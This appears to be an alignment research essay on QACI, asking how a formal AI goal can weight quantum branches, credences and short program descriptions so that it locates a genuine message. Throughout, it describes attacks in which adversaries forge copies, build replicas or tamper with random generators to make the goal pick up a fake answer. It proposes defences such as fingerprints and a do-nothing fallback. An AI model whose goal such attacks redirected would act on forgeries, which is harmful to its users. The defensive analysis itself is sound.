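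In QACI itself, though, the number of attempts helps less than this suggests. Each extraction program reads one place in a world-state, and specifying one of 2¹⁰⁰ disks takes about 100 bits, which divides the program's weight by 4¹⁰⁰. All 2¹⁰⁰ disks together therefore get only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight of one disk that can be specified without those 100 bits. The outcome depends mostly on whether the alien's most conspicuous disk has a shorter address than the laptop. If the archive and the question are on the same laptop, the hint that all of QACI's searches share already contains most of the laptop's address. This favours the laptop, but the protection comes from the address rather than from the string.

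Another option is to fix the question in advance by putting it in the archive or computing it from the archive. The alien would then have to guess all of it. But an extraction program could exploit the same link by reading the string from the archive, combining it with some blank cells, and "finding" the question there. That would take a second address instead of 1,000 bits.

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, avoids both problems, at least on paper. It is a short string that anyone can compute from a longer one but nobody can feasibly reverse. We propose that the authors draw a 1,000-bit string at random, seal it, and include its 256-bit fingerprint in the archive. The person later opens the file. About 2⁷⁴⁴ strings share each fingerprint, so the right string occurs in 2⁻⁷⁴⁴ of the branches that contain the archive and the laptop. An alien that makes 2¹⁰⁰ blind attempts matches it in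 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. The second fraction is 2⁻¹⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁴⁷, times the first. An extraction program deriving the string from the archive would have to supply the other 744 bits itself.

The protection equals the number of bits that the archive and the string share, so a longer string with the same fingerprint adds no protection. An alien that learns the fingerprint could try only matching strings, but finding each one would take about 2²⁵⁶ trials, or 2¹²⁸ steps with a quantum search. Anyone who reads the string itself can copy it without searching.

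The fingerprint also has a drawback. *QACI the problem of blob location* notes that if the question is quantum-random, replacing it with another may only require finding the branch where the generator produced the other one. With a fingerprint, that branch contains a different archive, so a search of this archive's future would not reach it. The insertion program would have to construct the altered world artificially.

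### When the target is missing

The ratio also goes wrong if there is no target and only copies remain. This could happen if someone pasted the wrong file into the formula or described physics in a way that excluded the laptop.

Leake and Persson's formula normalises the weights, rescaling them to add up to 1, unless the distribution is empty, in which case it stays empty. That exception would help if a missing target meant an empty distribution. Without collapse, however, some branch practically always contains a copy. If the copies have a total measure of 10⁻²⁷¹, normalising multiplies it by 10²⁷¹ and gives the copies all the weight.

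Yet skipping normalisation does not solve the problem, because a common factor does not change the ranking of actions. Copies with a total measure of 10⁻²⁷¹ would still determine that ranking if they were the only ones. Normalising does further harm when a formula does it for each case separately, as the earlier example of the spurious location showed.

Picking the heaviest answer is just as insensitive to scale. Leake uses that rule to pass a reply from one round of questions to the next, and worries that a truck might hit the person during the week. The suggested remedy is a large network of overlapping rounds, so that people in later rounds can notice when an earlier one failed and work from the others. This works well if a failure produces silence or nonsense. But when the genuine reply is missing, the heaviest remaining string with a valid signature may be a forgery, and people in later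 rounds would have to recognise it as one.

A fallback would give the AI something to compare the copies with. For instance, the sum could include a scoring function that favours doing nothing, with a fixed weight of 10⁻⁵⁰. This function would hardly matter while the target had most of the weight. If only copies with a total weight of 10⁻²⁷¹ were left, it would outweigh them by a factor of 10²²¹.

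### How small is too small?

The fallback acts as a soft minimum. It works only if the target's weight is much greater than 10⁻⁵⁰, but its weight relative to the whole quantum state is almost certainly far smaller than that.

We made a rough calculation from the user's ancestry alone. Two parents can pass on 2⁴⁶ combinations of their chromosomes, even if the chromosomes don't exchange segments. About 1,000 conceptions connect the user to ancestors ten generations back. If quantum noise settles each combination, as Albrecht and Phillips's argument suggests, this user exists in only about 2⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹³⁸⁴⁷, of the branches that contained those ancestors. A more common kind of machine could produce a given 1,000-bit string by accident with a measure near 10⁻³⁰¹. Any fixed minimum low enough to include the user's laptop would also include that accident.

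A minimum relative to a located record avoids this. Using the weight of a history, the relative measure of an event is

w(event given record) = w(record, then event) / w(record)

Chance events in ancestry happen before the record, so they appear in both weights and cancel. If an earlier record fixed the string, the laptop might write it in 90% of the record's future, while chance copies there total 10⁻²⁷¹. A minimum of 10⁻⁵⁰ then separates the two. If the string is quantum-random, the target's relative measure is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and no minimum will work. With the fingerprint, the relative measure is 2⁻⁷⁴⁴ for the target and 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ for the alien's blind copies, so a minimum of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ would separate them.

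The formal goal also needs to apply Born measure to the right event. If the wording of a long reply depended on 10,000 independent 50/50 chance events, each exact reply would have a relative measure of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and a minimum of 10⁻⁵⁰ would exclude all of them. The minimum should therefore apply to the event that the person stores some signed reply, whatever it contains. QACI's signatures help here because random noise will almost never produce a valid one.

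An attacker could still push the target below the minimum, for example by destroying the laptop in nearly every branch. With a fallback in place, the AI would then do nothing instead of what the attacker wants. That may be a serious loss, but it is much better than obeying a forgery.

### Copies that only need time

So far the number of attempts has been limited. Heat never stops making attempts, and the universe may last forever.

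A Boltzmann fluctuation, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, is an accidental drop in the entropy of a system that has settled into equilibrium. Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside. A drop of size ΔS has a probability of roughly

P ≈ e^(−ΔS)

in units that set Boltzmann's constant to 1. Putting 1,000 randomly set memory cells into one particular pattern lowers the entropy by 1,000 · ln 2, or about 693, and e⁻⁶⁹³ is the familiar 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Producing the memory out of empty space would cost vastly more. Small fluctuations are so much likelier than large ones that a typical fluctuated copy would come without a laptop or a user, and whatever followed it would be noise.

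The same reasoning leads to Boltzmann brains, observers who form by chance with false memories of a past. *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024) puts the time for such an observer to appear far beyond 10 to the power of 10⁶⁶ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

Endless time can undo the suppression. In *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026) call it plausible but not certain that the energy of empty space is constant. If it is, the universe will keep expanding until each region is nearly empty, a state called de Sitter space. Each observer there is surrounded by a horizon, which gives the region a small but permanent temperature. On the conventional view, everything that fits inside the horizon then fluctuates into existence infinitely often. In our formula, k eventually passes 2ⁿ for any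 finite n and the probability of at least one hit approaches 1, so a longer string only delays the copies.

Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, argue that in many-worlds these fluctuations may never happen. Their argument depends on what "fluctuation" means. The molecules in a hot gas really move, so they can fall into an unusual arrangement by chance. But when a quantum system is in a state of definite energy, nothing observable about it changes with time. If a ball on a spring is in its lowest energy state, for example, a position measurement would find it to the right of centre half the time, but the ball does not jump from side to side while nobody measures it.

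A measurement needs a device that is ready to record a result, and the decoherence that follows creates entropy. Neither is possible at equilibrium, and any detector left in empty de Sitter space would also reach equilibrium and stop working. The state may therefore contain a non-zero amplitude for a brain, or for a disk with the string on it, without any branch in which one exists. As the universe expands, matter crosses the horizon and each region quickly approaches equilibrium. Boddy and colleagues expect only a finite and presumably small number of fluctuations before it gets there.

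This holds only if there are infinitely many independent quantum states. *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (Boddy, Carroll and Pollack, 2015) explains how gravity might prevent that. Some physicists think that a horizon and its contents completely describe the universe. If so, the number of independent states would be finite, roughly e to the power of 10¹²². Disturbances could not escape for good, and the universe would eventually return close to every state it had been in, including those with fluctuations and copies. If the theory also allows a kind of empty space with zero energy, the number of states is infinite again and the quiet ending is possible.

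Even if the number of states is finite, fluctuated observers need not dominate. Carroll and colleagues show that if all the differences between energy levels are whole multiples of one small unit, the universe repeats exactly, and it can do so long before small fluctuations accumulate. Each cycle would contain one enormous drop in entropy, which could be our Big Bang, and relatively few fluctuated observers. The target event would also recur in every cycle, so the ratio of copies to targets over one cycle would hold for all time. *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (2026) instead denies that there is any real argument that the law of evolution in de Sitter space is constant in time. Without that constancy, the state need not recur.

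The dispute affects how a goal should define an occurrence. A projection operator for "this disk contains the string" gives a non-zero number even in a quiet vacuum where no disk ever forms, and QACI's sum of squared amplitudes has the same defect. Requiring decoherent histories does not fix this. Boddy and colleagues describe two sets of histories for the ball on its spring, each decoherent by itself. The ball stays in its resting state in one set and swings back and forth in the other. They tentatively propose counting an event only if it involves real branching between a large-scale system and its environment, and mention that repeated records in the environment might make this criterion objective. A laptop that writes a file leaves such records in the surrounding air and light, so a goal could require them.

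The interpretation of quantum mechanics matters here, although it made no difference to Born-weighted scores in ordinary cases. Boddy and colleagues expect even a system in equilibrium to truly fluctuate if collapse is a real physical process. An AI whose goal counted copies in the remote future would therefore have to find out whether collapse happens.

People have a separate reason not to worry about fluctuations. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, calls a theory cognitively unstable if it predicts that most observers arise from fluctuations, because if the theory were true, nobody could trust the observations that support it. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) contends that the usual case for being a Boltzmann brain contradicts itself. Neither argument solves the problem for a formula that sums over all computable worlds, because the formula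 includes worlds with endless fluctuations whether or not anyone could justifiably believe in them.

A weight that declines with time does protect it. At any moment, a given set of memory cells in equilibrium holds the string in only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the measure. If the time weights add up to 1, as QACI's do, those cells contribute at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in total, however long the universe lasts. A formal goal could instead search only the first year after a located record, which would avoid having to decide what happens in the remote future.

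## Credence about which branch one is in

The weighting rules discussed so far describe the quantum state from outside and give each branch a number. A person inside it sees only one branch. Several physicists and philosophers have tried to derive the Born measure as the self-locating credence of someone who doesn't yet know which branch they are in. Someone inside a branch can also say "the laptop on my desk" and thereby exclude every copy elsewhere. That ability would be very useful for a formal goal, but a formal goal has no such person in it.

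### Knowing everything except the outcome

As Greaves noted, a believer in many worlds who is about to measure a particle has nothing to be uncertain about. Lev Vaidman pointed out in 1998 that this changes if the person sleeps through the result. *In defence of the self-location uncertainty account of probability* (McQueen and Vaidman, 2018) describes an experimenter who takes a sleeping pill and wakes in room A if the outcome was a, or in room B if it was b. The rooms look the same from inside, so the two people who wake up may know the complete quantum state of the universe and still not know which room they are in. They can therefore sensibly ask how probable a is.

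Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argue that practically every measurement involves a moment when there are already several copies of the observer and none of them knows the result. A measuring device decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a human thought takes tens of milliseconds. The copies have no time to reason about the result in between, but one can still ask what credence they ought to have. Wallace thinks that in a quantum universe almost all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, are about where we are among the branches.

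Elga proposed that someone with exact duplicates should give equal credence to being each of the people in that group, including the original. In his example, Dr. Evil is in a base on the moon and learns that philosophers on Earth have built a replica of it with a duplicate of him inside. The two have identical experiences, so each should have a credence of 1/2 in being on the moon. Applied to branches, Elga's principle seems to support counting them, as Khawaja's rule does. Sebens and Carroll argue that the reasoning behind the principle leads to the Born rule instead.

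### Deriving odds of two to one

Sebens and Carroll start from the principle that your credence in a result should depend only on the state of yourself and the measuring device. Rewiring a screen in the next room shouldn't affect it, and neither should the spin of a particle in the Andromeda galaxy. Carroll and Sebens (2013), in *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty*, give a short derivation for a particle whose "down" result has twice the squared amplitude of "up". Before the observer looks, the state is

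0.577 |not looked; up; E₁⟩ + 0.816 |not looked; down; E₂⟩

where E₁ and E₂ are states of the environment. The derivation then has five steps.

1. Change only the environment, so that E₂ becomes an equal superposition of two distinct states. This divides the amplitude of 0.816 into two parts of 0.816/√2 = 0.577. There are now three branches of equal amplitude, one with "up" and two with "down". By the principle, the credence in "up" is the same as before.

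2. Suppose the environment contains two screens that the observer hasn't seen. One shows a digit and the other a letter. Compare two ways of wiring them:

| Wiring | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | up, shows 1, A | down, shows 2, B | down, shows 3, C |
| Second | up, shows 2, C | down, shows 3, A | down, shows 1, B |

Under both wirings, each digit and each letter appears in exactly one branch.

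3. The two wirings differ only in the screens, so the credence in "up" is the same under both. The observer can also ask about a screen instead of the particle. The particle and the other screen then count as environment, so the credence in "2" is the same under both wirings, and so is the credence in "C".

4. Under the second wiring, "up", "2" and "C" all occur in the same branch, so they have equal credence. They must then have equal credence under the first wiring too, where they occur in three different branches. Each branch therefore gets 1/3.

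5. Two of the three branches have "down", so its credence is 2/3. By step 1, this also holds for the original state.

Step 3 needs equal amplitudes, because if they were unequal, rewiring would change the state of the digit screen and the principle would not apply. Finer divisions give the Born rule for any ratio of whole numbers, and such ratios come arbitrarily close to every other ratio.

Sebens and Carroll call their derivation provisional. Step 1 increases the number of copies of the observer, so someone who thinks this number matters, as Khawaja does, can reject the principle at that step. Sebens and Carroll don't apply the principle to changes that create a duplicate elsewhere in space. For example, Dr. Evil could no longer ignore Neptune if the philosophers built another replica of him there.

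### One observer or several?

Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, objects that Sebens and Carroll get their several observers from a way of writing the equation. One can write the same state as

|not looked⟩ (0.577 |up; E₁⟩ + 0.816 |down; E₂⟩)

which suggests a single observer who has not yet interacted with the result and has no location to be uncertain about. Kent also asks what fact the observer could be ignorant of, if the division into branches is partly our choice. And when does the observer split? If it happens at the instant of a distant measurement, relativity provides no unique instant. If the splitting spreads at the speed of light, somebody has to explain how. Kent adds that if we did find an objective rule for identifying branches, it would be simpler to suppose that only one of them is real.

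Sebens and Carroll assume that the whole world splits whenever any part of it does, so events in Andromeda are almost certainly splitting people on Earth all the time. They suggest that the number of copies may depend on the reference frame while the credences do not.

McQueen and Vaidman agree with Kent about this proof. They imagine a student who writes a result in a notebook and leaves the notebook closed on a professor's desk. As long as the professor's body is the same in both branches, there is one professor in two worlds, and "Which world am I in?" has no answer. If the student gently rotates the building in one branch, there are two professors, and neither can tell which world they are in. But their bodies now differ according to the result, so rewiring a screen would change the joint state of the professor and that screen, and step 3 fails.

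McQueen and Vaidman's own argument uses symmetry. A particle is in an equal superposition of three distant places, and a person sleeps at each. Wherever a detector finds the particle, an assistant moves the sleeper there to an identical room. All three sleepers are in the same situation and exactly one is moved in each branch, so each should have a credence of 1/3 in having been moved. Now suppose that two of the three parts of the particle's state meet instead at a fourth place, where someone else is asleep. Nothing has changed near the sleeper at the remaining place, and McQueen and Vaidman assume that what happens in a region depends only on the quantum state in and around it. That sleeper's credence is therefore still 1/3, which leaves 2/3 for the person at the fourth place, equal to the squared amplitude there.

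Gao (2025), in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Ground the Born Rule?*, replies that each copy of a sleeper is in a definite room, whereas the local state in this argument is a mixture of both rooms. We don't find this decisive, because a person can use the mixture to describe where the copies are while being in only one of the rooms. *Probability, Self-Location, and Quantum Branching* objects more broadly that branching lacks the structure such probabilities need.

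In *Probability of self-location in the framework of the many-worlds interpretation*, Vaidman (2025) treats the Born rule as a postulate that these proofs make plausible. He counts two agents as distinct only if a local physical interaction could tell them apart before they open their eyes. The philosopher David Albert imagined a transporter that dresses Captain Kirk in blue or green depending on a quantum measurement. In Vaidman's view, there is only one Kirk until he looks at his outfit, but there are two if the transporter also sends him to a different place for each color. Those two can use the postulate to decide how to bet. Vaidman concedes that most experiments have no stage at which there are two distinct agents who have yet to see the result, but he finds it implausible that blindfolding the experimenter would change the statistics. Adlam and Barandes's objections to a Born axiom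 would also apply to this postulate.

### A goal with no observer

The laptop example has no observer waiting to learn which branch they are in. Whoever writes the goal could try to supply one, or something that does the same job, and we consider two ways of doing so.

The goal's authors could define the weight of "yes" as the credence that the AI reading the goal has, before it sees the message, that it is in a "yes" branch. If the arguments above are right, this credence should equal the Born measure, and the AI would have a reason to accept the weights. But the authors would have to decide whether the goal refers to the credence the AI has or the credence it ought to have. The AI could change its actual credence by editing its memory. The credence it ought to have depends on which rule is correct, so the authors would still have to choose between Sebens and Carroll's rule and Khawaja's.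 They would also have to specify the moment at which the credence counts, and by McQueen and Vaidman's standard there may never be a moment when there are two AIs and neither knows which branch it is in.

Unlike a fixed weight, a credence can also change when the AI reads the user's message. Suppose "yes" has a Born measure of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, and any action satisfies one message completely and the other not at all. If the goal uses these as fixed weights to average the two messages in every branch, much as QACI averages scoring functions, the AI carries out "yes" even where the user typed "no". If the numbers are credences about which message applies in the AI's own branch, the AI can read the message before acting and then obey it, so the user gets what they asked for in every branch.

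The other option is to designate a record, such as a printout of the string made one minute after noon. An event's weight would be its share of the branches that contain the printout:

w(event, then record) / w(record)

This requires no ignorance, and it helps even if the laptop's string is quantum-random. In nearly all branches that contain a correctly located printout, the laptop wrote that string, but an unconnected alien still has to guess all n bits. The ratio of copies to target therefore falls from about k, the number of attempts, to about k · 2⁻ⁿ, as it does when an earlier record fixed the string.

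As with any record, the formula must identify the printout by content that a copier could not easily guess. Identifying it by the 1,000 random bits alone would bring back the original problem.

The record should also exist before the user types the message. Suppose the branches where the user types "yes" have a measure of 0.9, those where the user types "no" have 0.1, and the designated record is a log that the AI writes when somebody launches it. An attacker who prevents the launch in 99% of the "yes" branches leaves "yes" with a measure of 0.009 and "no" with 0.1, so "no" gets about 92% of the weight.

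### The event in my own past

People often refer to things without describing them fully. "The message I received" means the one that reached the speaker, even if the same words exist on a million other disks. A goal could likewise refer to the event in the AI's own past.

In a branching world, whether such a phrase refers to one thing depends on whether it is about the future or the past. In a passage that Vaidman quotes, Saunders and Wallace argue that people can be ignorant of which branch is theirs even before it separates from the others. They use "branch" to mean an entire history, from the big bang to the end of time. On this view, two people with different futures can coincide until the split, and "what I will type next" can mean something different for each. Vaidman replies that nothing distinguishes them before the split, so the earlier person has a set of successors and no single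 future.

The two accounts agree about the past because everyone after the split has only one earlier self. So "what the user typed" refers to a single message when the AI uses the phrase after the split. Defining a goal by looking back from the AI is therefore safer than defining it by looking forward from the laptop.

An AI that looks back also doesn't need weights for "yes" and "no", since only one of them is in its past. Copies in branches that never led to this AI don't count, whatever their measure. Leake's suggestion of tying the question to the world-state in which the AI acts would have the same advantage. It would not locate QACI's answer, though, because in the AI's actual past the person never received the readable request and so never wrote the answer.

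Copies within the AI's own branch are harder to exclude. An alien may have written the string on a disk a thousand years ago, which puts the disk in the AI's past even though it did not lead to the AI's goal. We suggest a test, using something like QACI's insertion programs, that replaces the string at a candidate location, runs the world forward, and checks whether the AI's goal file now contains the replacement. Changing the laptop's string at noon changes the goal file, because the authors copied it from there, but changing the alien's disk or any of a million later copies does not. The formula would take the earliest location that passes. An attacker could still defeat this by tampering with the laptop beforehand so that it took its string from the attacker's disk.

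A formula also has no equivalent of "I", so it has to identify the AI by a description, perhaps of its code and its goal file, and several machines may fit that description. Suppose someone builds replicas of the AI and the laptop, and puts a different person at the replica laptop's keyboard. If each AI looks for the laptop in "my own past", the original will find the right one, but the replica will find the wrong one.

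If the goal depends on a message that the AI can read, the two machines can act differently after reading different messages. But if the goal depends on what the person would have answered, as in QACI, they may have no evidence that distinguishes them. The original AI is then in Dr. Evil's position. If there were a million exact replicas in the same branch, and the AI gave equal credence to being each of them or the original, it would be almost certain that it was a replica and would act on the impostor's answer. Sebens and Carroll think that if the philosophers scan Dr. Evil's base today, and nothing can stop them from building the replica next week, Dr. Evil should start to doubt what the date is. An attacker might therefore influence the AI with replicas that do not exist yet.

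### Two copies in the same branch

Born measure determines a branch's weight, but not how to divide that weight among several copies inside the branch. In *The Born Rule Dies*, Page (2009) shows that the usual form of the Born rule cannot settle this. In Page's simplest example, the universe has two regions, each with an observer who sees either 1 or 2 and doesn't know which region they are in. In the state |12⟩, the first observer sees 1 and the second sees 2.

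The probability of seeing 1 should be 1 in |11⟩ and 0 in |22⟩. In any superposition of |12⟩ and |21⟩ it should be 1/2, because exactly one observer sees each number. The usual Born rule gets a probability from a projection operator, which keeps part of the state and deletes the rest. But every suitable projection operator entirely keeps or entirely deletes at least one superposition of |12⟩ and |21⟩, giving that superposition a probability of 1 or 0 instead of 1/2. Page concludes that we need a further rule, and shows that several are compatible with the same quantum state.

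Aguirre and Tegmark (2011), in *Born in an Infinite Universe*, combine the Born measure of each branch with the fraction of its observers who see a given result. If N identical experiments each have a probability p of "up", this gives

P(up) = Σ C(N, n) · pⁿ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁿ · n/N = p

where n is the number of experiments that come out "up" and C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose them. The usual probability therefore survives the copying.

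Aguirre and Tegmark then argue that an infinite, statistically uniform space makes the Born rule redundant. The part of the state in which the fraction of ups differs from p by more than ε has a squared length of at most 2e^(−2ε²N). For a million experiments and ε = 0.01, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷, and it approaches zero as N grows. In the rest of the state, counting observers across space gives the Born probabilities. Squared length still matters in this account, because Aguirre and Tegmark have to assume that a part of the state with zero length can be ignored. Their result also covers only natural repetitions of one experiment, so it doesn't rule out an attacker changing the fractions by deliberately making copies.

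Sebens and Carroll instead give every observer the full squared amplitude of their branch, and then rescale the weights so they add up to 1. They illustrate this with a sleeper called Beauty. While she sleeps on Sunday night, someone makes a measurement with even odds of "up" and "down". After "down" she wakes on Monday. After "up" she wakes on Monday, loses her memory of that day, and wakes again on Tuesday. All three awakenings are in branches with a squared amplitude of 1/2, so each gets a credence of 1/3, and "up" gets 2/3.

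In a second version, "up" leads to another 50/50 measurement that decides whether she wakes on Monday or on Tuesday. These awakenings are in separate branches, each of measure 1/4, so "up" gets a credence of only 1/2. A quantum split divides a branch's weight instead of adding to it as duplication within the branch would.

The choice of rule greatly affects a goal. In an example of our own, the laptop's user types "yes" in every branch. In branches with a total measure of 0.1, an attacker also makes copies of the string, each followed by "no".

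| Rule | Weight of "no" with 99 copies | Weight of "no" with a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy gets the full measure of its branch (Sebens and Carroll) | 91% | 99.999% |
| The copies share the measure of their branch (Aguirre and Tegmark) | 9.9% | 10% |
| Each message counts once per branch (one of Page's rules) | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Sharing prevents the attacker from gaining weight in branches without copies. But if the attacker is active in every branch that contains the laptop, a million copies take nearly all the weight under this rule too. Counting each message once per branch makes repetition useless, although the attacker could write "no" in a thousand different wordings, each counted separately.

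The problem is worse when copies keep multiplying. Sebens and Carroll consider a branch whose amplitude shrinks as e^(−γt) while its observers multiply as e^(ωt). The total weight is finite only if γ exceeds ω/2. If a goal gave each copy full weight, exponential copying would also outgrow time weights like QACI's, which fall only as the inverse square of time.

### Applying the four tests

Credences that follow the Born rule pass the test about later splittings, as the second version of the Beauty case illustrates. They also work when the number of branches is vague. Sebens and Carroll note that their results hardly depend on how one divides the state into branches. Aguirre and Tegmark's sharing rule is equally stable if the description is detailed enough to determine how many copies each branch contains.

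A Born credence does no better than a Born weight on the test about longer patterns. But looking back from a correctly located record or AI does help, because a longer string then protects against chance copies even if the string is quantum-random.

An attacker gains nothing from deliberate quantum splitting under any of these rules, but does gain from copying, without limit under Sebens and Carroll's rule and up to the measure of the branches the attacker can reach under sharing. Tracing the goal file back to its source excludes mere copies of the string but not copies of the AI together with its apparent past, so an attacker who can build enough of those still passes off the wrong event as the target.

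## Weighting by the length of the shortest description

QACI multiplies squared amplitudes by a simplicity weight that favours short extraction programs. Program length could instead supply the entire weight, covering the choice of world, branch and place. This rule needs no separate theory of branches. It reproduces the Born measure with one kind of program, but other kinds give some extremely rare branches far more weight than their Born measure.

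### The universal distribution

Suppose someone feeds fair coin tosses, as zeros and ones, to a universal Turing machine U, which can run any program. The tosses spell out a given program of 10 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁰, and one of 11 bits with half that probability. The universal distribution gives each string x the probability that U outputs x:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum runs over all programs p that output x. The definition requires that no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. The shortest programs contribute most, so m(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest one. A string of a million zeros has a program of a few dozen bits, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits.

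Ray Solomonoff used this distribution for prediction. Solomonoff induction keeps every program whose output agrees with the data so far and averages their predictions for the next bit, giving shorter programs more weight.

### A world and a claw

UDASSA combines the universal distribution with an "absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. In Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, the weights apply to observer-moments, which are stretches of experience too short to contain a noticeable change. Under the assumption, you reason as if your present moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, with probabilities set by the universal distribution. Finney concedes that this seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3. A formal goal avoids that puzzle because it can give the same kind of weight to files without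 any assumption about what it is like to be a file.

Finney suspects that most of an observer's weight comes from programs with two parts. The first creates a universe, and the second selects the observer from it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls these parts the "world" and the "claw". The weight of a place is then the sum, over all such pairs that lead to it, of

2^(−(length of world + length of claw))

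Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) explains why the second part matters. A tiny program can write out the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). The resulting sequence contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe if such a record is finite. But finding the record requires a position number about as long as the record itself, so the program predicts nothing. Hutter therefore judges a theory together with the directions for locating the observer in it. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) gives the rule as minimising the sum of the two lengths. Many-worlds involves a milder form of the same trade-off, because the laws and the initial state may be simple but the directions to one particular branch can be very long.

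Leake has suggested fixing the world part as a single universal program that runs every other program. Everything is then part of the claw, and a distant planet, another branch and another universe are all places in one computation. This puts hostile agents in other universes in the same category as a misaligned AI in our own future, since both could make fakes that the claw might find. But the real laptop is no easier to find. Hutter notes that locating ourselves in such a computation is as hard as finding an ordinary theory of our universe, because the directions have to specify which program is ours.

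Leake also shows why the weight must belong to a place and not to the text found there. Suppose someone in a chat has written "I'm from" and you want to predict the next word. "Nuuk" is shorter than "California", so programs that only print the sentence favour "Nuuk". Programs that produce a world in which you read the sentence should favour "California", because more people live in California.

Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows what the shortest programs look like. They may not divide neatly into a world and a claw, since a program could use the same bits for both. The bit counts below are our own illustrations and assume that the programs do divide this way.

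### What it takes to name a branch

If the world program computes a quantum state without collapse, its output contains every branch, and the claw has to select one. Advocates of UDASSA propose a claw that computes the state at some time, reads a string of random bits called a seed, and uses the seed to sample an outcome with probability equal to its squared amplitude.

A branch of measure 1/8 then corresponds to one eighth of the seeds, for instance all those that begin with 010. The claw needs three bits to reach it, on top of the sampling procedure. In general, a branch of measure p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so its weight is proportional to

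2^(−log₂(1/p)) = p

which is the Born measure. If a laboratory in the "no" branch makes ten two-way measurements with even odds, each of the 1,024 new branches takes ten more bits, and their combined weight is 1,024 · 2⁻¹⁰ = 1 times what it was. Later splittings therefore leave the weights alone, and so does describing the same branches in finer detail.

One reason for the sampler to square the amplitudes is simplicity. A sampler that used their absolute values instead would have to rescale them at every moment, because their sum changes as branches divide, and in an infinite universe the sum may be infinite. Advocates of squaring also point out that our observations are typical if branches are sampled by squared amplitude, but extremely improbable if they are sampled by absolute value. They treat the choice of sampler like a law of physics, which people accept because it is simple and fits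 the data. This makes the Born rule no more mysterious than other laws, but it doesn't derive the rule from program length.

A goal that sums over all claws also includes the other samplers. Suppose a sampler that picks configurations with equal probability takes 50 more bits to describe than the Born sampler. The blank disk, whose bits almost never flip, holds the 1,000-bit string in only 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the total Born measure. The equal-probability sampler raises the disk's weight to about 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁰, or 10⁻³¹⁶, relative to the laptop that almost never errs. That weight is still too small to matter, and it shrinks as the string gets longer.

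### When every bit reads zero

Claws that skip the sampling are more troublesome. Suppose a quantum device fills a register with 10,000 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The branch where every bit is 0 has measure 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, and the sampler needs 10,000 bits to reach it. But after locating the register, a claw can include the instruction "take the part of the state where all the bits are 0, rescale it to length 1, and continue". If the instruction takes 40 bits, the branch gets a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁹⁹⁸ times its Born measure.

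This calculation and its application to goals are our own, but a similar, simpler objection came up in an early online discussion of UDASSA. A reader noted that ten heads in a row have a shorter description than an irregular sequence, so UDASSA should make people see simple sequences more often than they do. One reply was that this objection would also apply to Solomonoff induction, which gives simple sequences extra weight too. Once a process has looked random for a long time, a sudden switch to "always heads" needs extra instructions, much as a sudden change in the laws of physics would. The reader answered that in ordinary induction the program has to explain only what the world does, whereas UDASSA also applies a preference for simplicity to observers who all exist in the same world.

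The reply successfully defends everyday predictions. With ten tosses, an instruction of 40 bits is longer than the seed it replaces, and it adds only 2⁻⁴⁰ to a weight of 2⁻¹⁰. Long sequences can gain much more, but very few do. At most one sequence in 2ᵏ has a description at least k bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to describe more. Branches whose seeds can be shortened by at least 100 bits therefore make up at most 10⁻³⁰ of the total Born measure.

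The reader's distinction matters for branches that almost nobody sees, because a goal has to give those a weight too. Suppose an unrelated machine's memory fills with noise while the laptop's string sits on its disk. A claw can select the branch in which the memory matches the disk, and then point at the memory. It doesn't have to contain the string, because it can read it from the disk. If the matching instruction takes 40 bits, all the chance copies that such claws find can together have up to 2⁻⁴⁰ of the laptop's weight, whether the string has 1,000 bits or a million. Under the Born measure, each additional bit would halve the weight of any one copy. Unrestricted claws therefore fail the first of our tests, and a cutoff at 10⁻⁵⁰ would not exclude these copies.

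An attacker could exploit the same loophole. Suppose the user would type "yes", and the attacker arranges for the laptop to replace this with "no" whenever its random number generator produces 10,000 bits that a compression program can reduce to 5,000. The branches where this happens have a total Born measure of at most about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, but they are exactly the branches that short claws can specify. If the machine uses one bit to choose between reading a seed and computing one, the computed seeds could in principle have as much weight as all the others together. The weighting rule would then give extra weight to some of the maverick branches that worry Hsu.

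The problem recurs with dates. UDASSA seems well suited to an endless universe because most distant moments take many bits to specify, which keeps the total weight finite. But a round number such as 10 to the power of 10⁶⁶ takes only a few dozen bits to specify, so a fluctuation in exactly that year could outweigh one in a much earlier year that has no short description.

### Allowing only Born sampling

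The obvious remedy is to forbid claws from rescaling. The directions may name any event, but the formula then multiplies by the event's Born measure:

weight = 2^(−(length of world + length of directions)) · (Born measure of the event)

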